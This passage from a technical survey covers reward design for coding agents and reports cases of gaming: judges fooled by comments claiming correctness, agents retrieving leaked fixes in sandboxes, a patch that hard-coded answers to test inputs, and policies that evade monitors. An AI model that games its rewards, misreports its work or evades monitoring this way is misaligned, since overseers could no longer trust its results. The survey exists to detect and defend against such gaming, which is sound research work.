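The judge scores the candidate actions without seeing their results, since executing them would require a separate environment for each. In another version, copies of the agent each continue for five or seven steps in their own environments. The judge, which can now see the outputs, then compares the resulting segments in pairs and keeps the one that wins most often. Longer segments differ more and are easier to compare, but the agent can continue a bad habit until the next comparison.

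The team fine-tuned the same 36-billion-parameter model on 500 attempts collected in each way:

| Training attempts | Resolve rate | Attempts with an avoidable error | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing attempts, no judge | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Best of 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Best of 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Best of 3 seven-step segments | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
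| Best of 3 five-step segments | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The model resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. All four versions with the judge beat ordinary filtering by tests, and the best version led by six percentage points, or 30 issues. The judge also helped when the model being trained was stronger than the judge. A model that started at 48.0%, compared with 43% for the judge, resolved 50.6% of the issues after training on judged attempts and 46.8% after training on passing attempts alone.

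Some of this gain may come from the reference patch. A judge given the patch can steer the agent towards the file the developer changed under almost any criteria, and Huang and colleagues did not test a judge that had the patch but not the criteria. The policy then imitates choices made with hindsight, such as opening the right file before any evidence pointed there, and may learn to guess confidently when a developer would have looked for clues first.

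The workflow criterion can also reward an agent for merely appearing diligent. After training with the best of five actions, the agent ran tests in 87.8% of attempts, up from 81.7% with ordinary filtering. But the team counted tests by searching for keywords, which doesn't distinguish a useful test from one that could never fail.

### Recovering good work from failed attempts

ByteDance's method still discards every failed attempt, even those that contain good work. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an open framework led by Microsoft Research, recovers some of that work for imitation. The model that made a failed attempt rereads it with the test result and estimates at key steps how likely the agent was to succeed from there. A program fills in the estimates between those steps and keeps the stretches where the estimate rises by at least 0.05 per step.

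For example, the estimate might rise from 0.2 to 0.4 when the agent finds `parse_duration` and to 0.6 when it reproduces the bug, then fall to 0.1 after a bad edit. Fine-tuning would train the policy to imitate the search and the reproduction but not the edit. The earlier steps would still be in the policy's context.

Adding such stretches from 32,000 failed attempts to 32,000 successful attempts raised the resolve rate from 59.3% to 61.2%. But this also increased the amount of training data, and there was no comparison with randomly chosen stretches of failed attempts. The result therefore shows that failed attempts contain useful material, but not that the estimates find the best parts.

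### Rewarding an agent for testing its own work

Orchard also used a conduct score in online reinforcement learning, alongside the test-based reward. An LLM judge reads the whole attempt after it ends and gives seven marks between 0 and 1. The mark for the fix itself has a weight of 0.15. The other six have a total weight of 0.85 and cover the tests, scripts and checks the agent used to verify its work. Of the seven, the mark for whether these tests are relevant to the reported problem has the largest weight.

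The judge sees the reference patch and the names of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, but only to assess the agent's own tests. It may not mark an agent down for fixing the bug differently from the developer. An error message in the attempt does not lower the score by itself, since failed commands are a normal part of debugging, but the agent loses marks for ignoring a failure, misreporting it or submitting despite it.

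With these weights, a wrong patch with excellent tests could score 0.85, and a correct patch that the agent never checked could score 0.15. The score therefore makes sense only as an addition to the hidden tests.

| Training of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Resolve rate, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.4% |
| Test-based reward with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conduct score | 69.7% |

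Balanced groups are meant to contain both passing and failing attempts. The trainer samples 16 attempts at an issue and, where possible, picks eight of which three to five passed. The conduct score beats this method by 0.6 points, or three issues, which is too small a lead to show that rewarding self-testing helps an agent resolve more issues.

It might still produce better-tested patches. The judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent's self-verification improved along with its resolve rate. But training optimised that score, so its rise can't show whether the agent tested its work better or only wrote tests that the judge rated highly.

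An independent check would be to run the agent's own tests on the original code and on the reference patch, and count how many are FAIL_TO_PASS tests. Orchard already has the environments for this, because it runs the hidden tests.

### Writing criteria for each issue

Orchard's seven criteria are the same for every issue. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker vivo, uses a model to write separate criteria for each one. These specify which files or functions the agent should work on, what kind of change to make and roughly how many steps to take. They also cover discipline, such as not repeating a check that has already proved useless. For the duration bug, a criterion might require a change to the number pattern in `parse_duration` instead of a special case for "1.5h".

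A trained scorer then reads the completed attempt and estimates how well it meets the criteria. Its training data consists of pairs of attempts at the same issue. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible and a language model preferred the conduct of one. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected attempt, training minimises

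$$-\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred attempt's score rises above the other's.

For online reinforcement learning, the team combined the score $s$ with the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so every passing attempt gets a higher reward than any failing one. With $\gamma = 0.7$, failing attempts get at most 0.3 and passing attempts get at least 0.7.

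SWE-RM's reward also ranks every pass above every failure, but without this gap. In the earlier example of one pass with a score of 0.3 and three failures with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, SWE-RM's formula gave the best failure an advantage of +0.41. With the gap, the four rewards are 0.79, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.03, and the same failure gets an advantage of −0.13. Even with the gap, that failure could still get a reward above the mean in a group of eight with a single pass. When every attempt fails, the score alone determines which attempts training reinforces, as it does with SWE-RM.

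| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests alone | Tests and conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Training with the conduct score raised the two models' resolve rates by 2.7 and 2.4 points over training on tests alone. For the smaller model, however, training on tests alone had lowered the resolve rate, so training with the conduct score left it only 1.1 points above its starting point. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue than when trained on tests alone. A simple length penalty might have achieved some of that reduction, but Han and colleagues did not compare the two.

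A limit on steps can discourage useful work. An agent that also checks "1.25h" and "90m" takes more steps than one that stops after "1.5h". Orchard's score would probably be higher with the extra checks, but SWE-TRACE's may count them as waste. The criteria that name files and functions can lower the score of a correct fix made elsewhere, as location rewards can.

The evidence for choosing good steps is stronger in imitation learning than in online training. Before reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues built their fine-tuning data much as ByteDance did, by picking one of several actions at each step. Their selector could run the tests and was given the bug's location. Fine-tuning on the selected attempts instead of ordinary successful ones raised the resolve rate from 33.6% to 37.8% for the smaller model and from 56.4% to 59.2% for the larger.

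The scorer can also choose actions after training, when no reference patch is available. This raised the larger model's resolve rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Sampling several complete attempts reached 69.9% but took 64 minutes per issue instead of 37.

### Predicting which code users keep

Developers who use an agent also react to its work by asking for corrections, reverting changes or merging the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a four-billion-parameter verifier on such reactions. They divided 38,241 conversations with OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, into about 152,000 segments, each of which starts with a user's request and ends when the agent says it has finished the work.

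The main outcome is code survival, the fraction of lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged change. If the agent writes ten lines and the developer replaces two before merging, survival is 0.8. Only 4% of segments have this label, because the team had to trace each one to particular commits.

To use the rest, OpenAI's o3 marked every segment for up to 24 features without seeing the outcome. Thirteen describe the agent's faults, such as insufficient testing or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's reply, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure problems. The critic learns to predict the features and the outcome together. In outline, its loss for one segment is

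$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \ell(\hat{f}_j, f_j) + m\,\ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $f_j$ are the features that apply, $y$ is the outcome, the hats mark predictions, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. The switch $m$ is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 otherwise. A segment without a label therefore still teaches the critic to recognise faults. In the version that selected best, $y$ is 1 only if every line survived.

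The team tested selection on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts per issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. For 148 of the 500 issues, some attempts passed and others failed, so the result depended on which attempt was selected.

| How to choose one of eight attempts | Resolve rate on the 148 issues |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained on benchmark attempts only | 45.6% |
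| Critic trained on code survival, without the features | 63.6% |
| Critic trained on code survival and the features | 73.8% |

The full critic beat random choice by 15.9 points, but the gain over all the issues was 4.6 points, from 73.2% to 77.8%. The features clearly helped here, but the result depended on the form of the outcome label. A version with the same features that predicted the exact survival fraction also got 45.6%.

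The critic can also reduce the number of attempts. Stopping at the first attempt that scores above 0.5 takes 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, 83% fewer, and resolves 17.7 percentage points more of the 148 issues than choosing an attempt at random. Early stopping is a less convincing test of the critic's ranking, because the critic trained only on benchmark attempts still gained 12.9 points this way, despite doing worse than chance at picking the best of eight.

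Wang and colleagues did not use the critic as a reward in online reinforcement learning. They did use it to choose segments for a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate, with the same number of segments in each collection:

| Segments for fine-tuning | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.6% |
| Random | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 50.4% |

The critic's choices added 1.2 points, or six issues, while the real outcomes added 3.8.

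Training on real outcomes can also reward the wrong behavior. In real-world segments, four faults were each associated with a success rate four to six percentage points higher: repeating a failed action, adding unrequested features, taking risky steps without permission and mishandling files. In the benchmark data, repeating failed actions lowered the success rate by about 20 points. The real-world result may arise because long, ambitious sessions contain more faults and also more code that developers want. A critic trained to predict success could still learn to treat such faults as good signs.

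Users also keep code with faults they haven't noticed. If a patch for the duration bug handles only halves, a developer who tests it with "1.5h" will see it work and may merge it unchanged. But under the strict label, a correct patch counts as a failure if the reviewer renames one variable.

### Training on users' replies directly

*The Verification Horizon* argues against turning user feedback into a reward model, even though such a model could score any number of attempts with little computation. Users want very different things and rarely state them fully, so a fixed model can learn only a simplified version of their wishes. The Qwen Team expects a stronger policy to exploit the difference between that version and what users actually want, so it trains the policy directly on the feedback.

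The feedback comes from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. An LLM judge labelled 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's response. The judge had to base each label on the user's own words and choose "neutral" in unclear cases. Of the rounds that did not introduce a task, 20.0% were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Engineers seldom praised good work and usually moved on to the next request.

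Training uses a preference loss called Span-KTO. For each positive or negative round, it compares the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given everything before it. $R$ is positive when training has made the response more likely. If $z$ is a running average of $R$, the loss is

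$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta(R-z)) & \text{for a positive round} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma(-\beta(R-z)) & \text{for a negative round} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_w$, $\lambda_l$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that set the strength of the training. Minimising it makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The effect fades as $R$ moves away from $z$. At $\beta(R-z) = 4$, the slope is only 7% of its maximum, so training doesn't keep pushing on a response it has already changed a lot. The policy simply imitates the neutral rounds.

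Plain fine-tuning imitates every round, including those that users rejected. It reached 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while Span-KTO reached 59.8%. On an internal benchmark of software engineering tasks, plain fine-tuning reached 14.8% and Span-KTO reached 28.1%. The team compared the best checkpoint from each method, which may inflate both results somewhat.

Discarding the rejected rounds lowered the average resolve rate across three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those rounds 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%, but giving them 50% lowered it to 35.1%. A rejected round can contain many sound steps, such as finding the right file and running the tests, and discarding the round loses those too.

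Span-KTO also changed how the model behaved when it failed. A judge agent scored the model's conduct on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in six categories. On unresolved issues, Span-KTO scored 34.5% higher than plain fine-tuning for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. On resolved issues, no category improved by more than 6.8%. Pass-or-fail scoring would not measure the improvement on unresolved issues.

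### A reward model or the feedback itself

The Qwen Team's warning about reward models is plausible, because training against weak verifiers has collapsed elsewhere. But the team compared Span-KTO only with other fine-tuning methods, and did not train a reward model on its feedback to test whether a policy would exploit that model. The OpenHands results don't refute the warning, because Wang and colleagues used their critic only where the policy could not adapt to it. They also caution that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward gaming.

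Their fine-tuning experiment does support the claim that a model of users loses information, since real survival labels gave about three times the critic's gain. But those labels covered only a few thousand segments, while the critic can score every segment. The critic can also choose between new attempts before any user has seen them, which Span-KTO was not designed to do. For an agent whose weights are fixed, there is better evidence for the critic than for Span-KTO.

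Training directly on feedback still relies on a proxy, because an LLM judge has to interpret each reply. The judge labels the reply positive, neutral or negative and also records whether the user's complaint was fair, but the published loss uses only the label. A correct response that an engineer wrongly rejected therefore counts as negative.

With a fixed set of conversations, the policy can't search for responses that exploit such errors. That protection weakens if the team repeats the cycle with conversations from each new model, as it hopes to do. Users may complain less when an agent summarises a partial fix reassuringly than when it admits what it left unfinished, and each cycle would then favour the reassuring summary. A later bug report might expose the flaw, but neither measure would include it, because Span-KTO's labels come from the conversation itself and code survival is measured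 when the change is merged.

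## How agents game these rewards and how to catch it

A weakness in a judge harms training only if the policy produces patches that exploit it. Researchers can test whether superficial features mislead a judge by editing code and scoring it again, but they have to train a policy against that judge to find out whether the policy learns to use those features.

### Superficial cues that change a verdict

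*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tested six language models as judges of programming contest solutions. For each of five languages, the researchers took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution, and removed all comments from the code. The judge read the problem and a solution, without tests or a reference, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers then added one of six superficial features, none of which changed what the program did, and asked again.

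The table shows the share of Python programs that two of the judges accepted.

| Added feature | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
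| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Comments declaring the code correct raised every judge's assessments the most. They increased acceptance of wrong programs by 12 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Claude, so a policy that can't fix a bug could still improve its chance of a reward by adding one. Comments about a different task lowered assessments the most. Outdated comments in real repositories may therefore lower a correct patch's score.

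Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. Six unused functions made the average wrong program about four times as long and raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 37% to 55%. Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict roughly halved the average effect of the six features on wrong programs, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

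Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judge's prompt but not the code. Three judges each chose the better of two answers, for 5,352 pairs from code generation, code repair and test writing. In most conditions, the prompt included a note about the first answer that had no bearing on its correctness. For two of the judges, the team ran every pair in both orders, so the note sometimes favoured the right answer and sometimes the wrong one.

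The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code repair show how often it chose the first answer:

| Note about the first answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 51% |
| A revision edited for clarity and correctness | 88% | 80% |
| Written in a confident tone | 93% | 87% |
| Long and detailed | 51% | 38% |

The note about tone made the judge treat right and wrong answers almost the same. The note about length made the judge less likely to choose the answer, whereas Moon and colleagues found that extra code raised acceptance. The effect of a cue apparently depends on the judge and on how the cue is presented.

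The third judge, a GPT model, was more accurate but still changed its verdicts. On test writing, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note described the right answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia. Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only with the right answer first, so when a favourable note raised its accuracy, it may have been favouring that answer rather than judging better.

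A policy doesn't normally write the judge's prompt, but a training pipeline can add such notes by accident, for instance by including which model wrote a patch or that the patch is a second revision.

### Judges that reject correct code

Judges also make errors that no policy has provoked. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct and half with a known bug. They asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a proposed fix. GPT-4o's results on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, were:

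| What the judge had to write | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 35.9% | 3.7% | 0.80 |
| Verdict and explanation | 74.1% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 87.9% | Near 0% | 0.56 |

For a yes-or-no judge, the AUC is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of buggy ones rejected, so it can be calculated from the other two columns. With the third prompt, the judge almost never accepts a buggy program, but it would be nearly useless as a reward because it gives almost every attempt the same score.

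Other models reacted less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate on MBPP rose only from 58.5% to 62.3%, and Mistral Small's fell when it was asked for an explanation. In 48% of the false rejections with an explanation, the judge mainly complained of faulty logic, often without giving an input that would show the fault. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the judge's own fix against tests before trusting a rejection.

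GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs in the contest data but under 4% in this study, which used a different prompt and different bugs, so an error rate measured on one collection does little to predict the rate on another. Both studies used small, self-contained programs. Their figures show that these weaknesses exist, but not how often they would affect patches to a repository.

### From a biased judge to a policy that exploits it

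The idea that training can exploit a learned score comes from work on reward models that predict human preferences. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimising against such a model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a separate "gold" reward model, as *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

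$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the judge should measure, $B$ is the effect of its biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward gaming means that training increases the average of $B$. Subtracting the group's average, as group-relative training does, gives for attempt $i$

$$J_i - \bar{J} = (r_i - \bar{r}) + (B_i - \bar{B}) + (\epsilon_i - \bar{\epsilon})$$

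Suppose four patches for the duration bug are equally wrong and should score 0.1, but one contains a comment that raises its score to 0.3. That patch gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes the comment more likely. Once all four patches contain the comment, they all score 0.3 and every advantage is 0. The average reward has doubled from 0.15 to 0.3, but the code is no better. Nothing in the reward discourages the comment.

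The clearest recorded cases come from tasks other than repository repair. (The closest case for repositories is the collapse in SWE-World, whose non-reasoning reward model accepted quick, invalid patches.) In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages and compared three judges as the reward. Two were static, scoring source code and fixed screenshots. The model learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript, which inflated the static judges' scores without a matching gain in test results.

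The third judge scored frames from a recording of the page running in a real browser, together with the source code, against a rubric. To make the recording, a planner used the page's structure to write a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries, and a program carried them out. Under this reward, test scores rose higher and code length stayed stable, which the Qwen Team attributes to rewarding what the page does when it runs. The result supports execution as a defence, but it also means the most robust of the three judges was not execution-free.

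*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy on open-ended tasks against one judge, then had three frontier judges from other model families check its answers. The training judge sometimes marked criteria as met when the panel judged them unmet. Stronger training judges made this much less common but didn't eliminate it.

Even a strong judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. For example, a rubric for patches that omits readability could lead a policy to write code that is harder to read but still satisfies every criterion.

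### Predicting which loophole comes first

An audit of a judge may find a dozen flaws, and a team can't fix them all before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the team can predict which flaw the policy will exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge that compared the model's answer to the reference. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, like a single punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct.

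Training can reinforce a loophole only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get a loophole's exposure, the number of undeserved rewards to expect per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Exposure is $N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that show the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and is wrongly accepted 95% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The judge is worse at catching the second pattern, but the policy should learn to exploit the first one sooner.

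The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The team planted 14 kinds at different rates in a short round of fine-tuning, then measured exposure before reinforcement learning began. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first loophole it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false acceptance rate alone predicted the first loophole in six of those 12 runs, and the policy's own tendency to produce each pattern predicted it in two. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, exposure predicted which loophole the policy would exploit first and roughly when.

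A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. Newer judges can also be fooled. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, accepted a lone bracket as the answer to 85% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each planted pattern at most 1.5% of the time.

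Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn a reward. An accepted exploit there had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems. This suggests that an overly strict judge would give more weight to any exploit it accepts, because rejecting most correct patches makes rewards rare within each group, as they are on hard problems.

The study used a small policy, mathematics problems and planted patterns, which is a very different setting from an agent editing a repository, but its calculation is easy to repeat for repositories. Suppose that 3% of a policy's patches are wrong fixes that special-case the issue's example, and that the verifier accepts 40% of them. At 512 patches per step, training reinforces about six such patches every step. Nobody knows how many it takes for a coding agent to adopt the habit, but comparing these counts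 across flaws shows which one to fix first. The comparison leaves out any pattern that nobody has thought to count.

### Tests have the same two problems

The Qwen Team evaluates rewards on three criteria: whether they are practical to produce for every training attempt (scalability), how much of the user's intent they capture (faithfulness), and whether they stay correct when a policy is optimising against them (robustness). In the team's view, tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent, LLM judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't review enough attempts.

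Despite the description "fairly robust," agents gamed repository tasks in the team's own runs. Before training, the team had removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still retrieved traces of the solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts.

The team then added a behaviour monitor, which checks each attempt's commands, network access and opened files for known ways of accessing the answer. The trainer lowers the reward when the monitor finds one. The table divides the attempts that passed the tests into clean ones and gamed ones, which triggered the monitor. Each figure is a share of all attempts.

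| Benchmark | No monitor: passed | Clean | Gamed | Monitor: passed | Clean | Gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 23.8% | 67.2% | 66.3% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.22% | 28.57% | 61.1% | 60.53% | 0.56% |

Monitoring lowered the average pass rate by almost eight points but raised the clean rate by 20 points. A team that looked only at the pass rate would have wrongly kept the unmonitored model.

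The same monitor helped train the policy and measure the result, so some of the drop in gaming may come from shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites earlier work in which policies learned to evade monitors during training. A second monitor that never affects the reward, or a manual check of some clean passes, would show whether this happened here.

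Replacing tests with an execution-free reward wouldn't have prevented this kind of gaming. A copied fix is a correct patch, so a learned verifier or a rubric judge would probably give it full marks, as textual similarity does.

A policy can also pick up the habit in earlier training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine current models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM in an environment with no network access and no trace of the later fixes. All the models except Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui believes they learned this in training environments that leaked answers. However, the experiment doesn't show where the habit came from, and some of the counted actions, such as listing the system's libraries, could have innocent reasons.

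Tests can also accept a wrong patch when nothing has leaked. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write wrong patches that pass. On the benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 (unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name), it succeeded for nine of 112 tasks. But Rajan found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from the benchmark's five leading models. Both counts are minimums. Models seem to submit such patches far less often than they could.

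The rate was higher in one set of training data, where Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests but differed from the reference patch. Language models made the final judgements, without a human check, and classed 6.9% of the attempts as wrong fixes. One of these patches detected the test's random inputs and returned answers from a stored table.

Rajan also tried to repair weak tests. A language model wrote new tests to catch known wrong patches, and an LLM judge decided whether each test would work. A useful test has to pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one, which Rajan could often check by running it. In the later version of the audit, first posted in June 2026, execution could settle 61 of the judge's approvals:

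| Tests that the judge approved | Worked | Failed on the reference patch | Passed on both patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check before the judge | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Tests run on the reference patch first | 26 | 0 | 16 |

The LLM judge was wrong on 30 of the 61 cases. Without the preliminary check, it judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Running the tests once on the reference patch raised the share of correct approvals from 26% to 62%, so an LLM judge shouldn't decide a question that a quick test run could answer.

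### What to watch during training

A team can't tell from the average reward whether a policy is gaming it, because gaming raises the reward too. The team needs at least one measure that training doesn't optimise. For repositories, the best choice is the clean resolve rate on issues held out from training, with tests that someone has already checked.

In this invented example, a team trains an agent against a learned verifier. Every 20 steps, the agent makes four attempts at each of 250 held-out issues, and the team runs the tests. Engineers also review 30 patches that the verifier accepted.

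| Step | Average reward | Held-out resolve rate | Median changed lines | Patches engineers approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 38% | 14 | 22 of 30 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 42% | 15 | 23 of 30 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 45% | 16 | 23 of 30 |
| 60 | 0.64 | 45% | 21 | 19 of 30 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 42% | 29 | 14 of 30 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 37% | 41 | 9 of 30 |

The reward rises at every step, but by step 100 the agent resolves fewer issues than before training. The first warning comes at step 60, when the resolve rate is still at its best but the gap between reward and resolve rate has grown from four points to 19, and patches are about a third longer than at step 40. The patches may be longer simply because the agent has started to add tests, so it's worth reading some of them at this point.

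At step 80 the resolve rate is three points lower, a drop that chance could almost explain. The engineers' verdicts make that explanation unlikely, so the team should stop there and return to the model from step 40. Waiting for a statistically certain fall in the resolve rate would waste another 20 steps.

The held-out tests require 1,000 runs every 20 steps. With 512 attempts per step, using tests as the reward would require more than 10,000 runs over the same period, so a verifier still avoids about 90% of them. If the team uses the held-out issues to choose a checkpoint, it needs another set for reporting the final result.

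The engineers' sample should favor the most informative patches, which are high-scoring patches that fail the tests, followed by high-scoring patches that are unusually long or full of comments. For issues without tests, a panel of judges from other model families can replace the tests, preferably with some verdicts given without the rubric. The panel's verdicts are weaker evidence than test results, because the comment declaring the code correct misled every judge that Moon and colleagues tested.

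### What to hide from the judge

The judge's input should exclude anything that can change its verdict without changing the code's behaviour. That includes the name of the model that wrote the patch, any earlier scores, and the agent's own claims of success, which appeared to sway R2E-Gym's verifier. A judge that compares two patches should do so in both orders. The input can still include commands and their outputs, though the agent writes many of the scripts that produce those outputs.

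Comments are harder to deal with because good code includes useful comments. One solution is to score correctness on a copy of the patch without new comments, and to judge readability separately. It also helps to score a sample of patches with and without their comments before training. If the scores differ much, the policy will probably learn to use comments to raise its reward.

A program can judge whatever follows fixed rules. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares identifiers exactly, uses a language model only for flexible text, and includes checks against gaming. On 450 labelled attempts, 99% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging alone. For patches, a program can check the syntax and look for edits to existing tests and added functions that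 nothing calls.

*RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also lists other defences, including ensembles of reward models and a method that randomly drops some rubric criteria at every step so that the rubric keeps changing. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its models make different mistakes, and dropping criteria doesn't help when the judge applies all of them with the same bias.

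### When to refresh the reward and when to stop

The Qwen Team updates its monitor after every training interval. An agent reviews a sample of new attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring shortcut to the list. A learned verifier also needs regular updates, with new attempts labelled by tests and added to its training data. A good time to update it is when the exposure of some wrong pattern starts to grow, usually before the resolve rate falls.

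Fixing one loophole may delay gaming only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first loophole a policy had exploited and repeated the run, the policy exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. Each refresh of the verifier should therefore cover all high-exposure patterns. A refresh also changes the reward scale, so the old and new verifiers should both score the same batch of attempts before anyone compares reward curves.

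The stopping rule should be in writing before the run starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to keep training. A reasonable rule is to stop after two consecutive checks in which the reward has risen and the held-out resolve rate has fallen, or after one such check if the engineers' approvals have also dropped sharply.

After stopping training, the team should both repair the verifier and return to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose 40% of the policy's patches show a bad pattern, and the repaired verifier still accepts 5% of those bad patches. At 512 patches per step, training would reinforce about ten of them every step. From a checkpoint where only 2% of patches show the pattern, it would reinforce about one every two steps.
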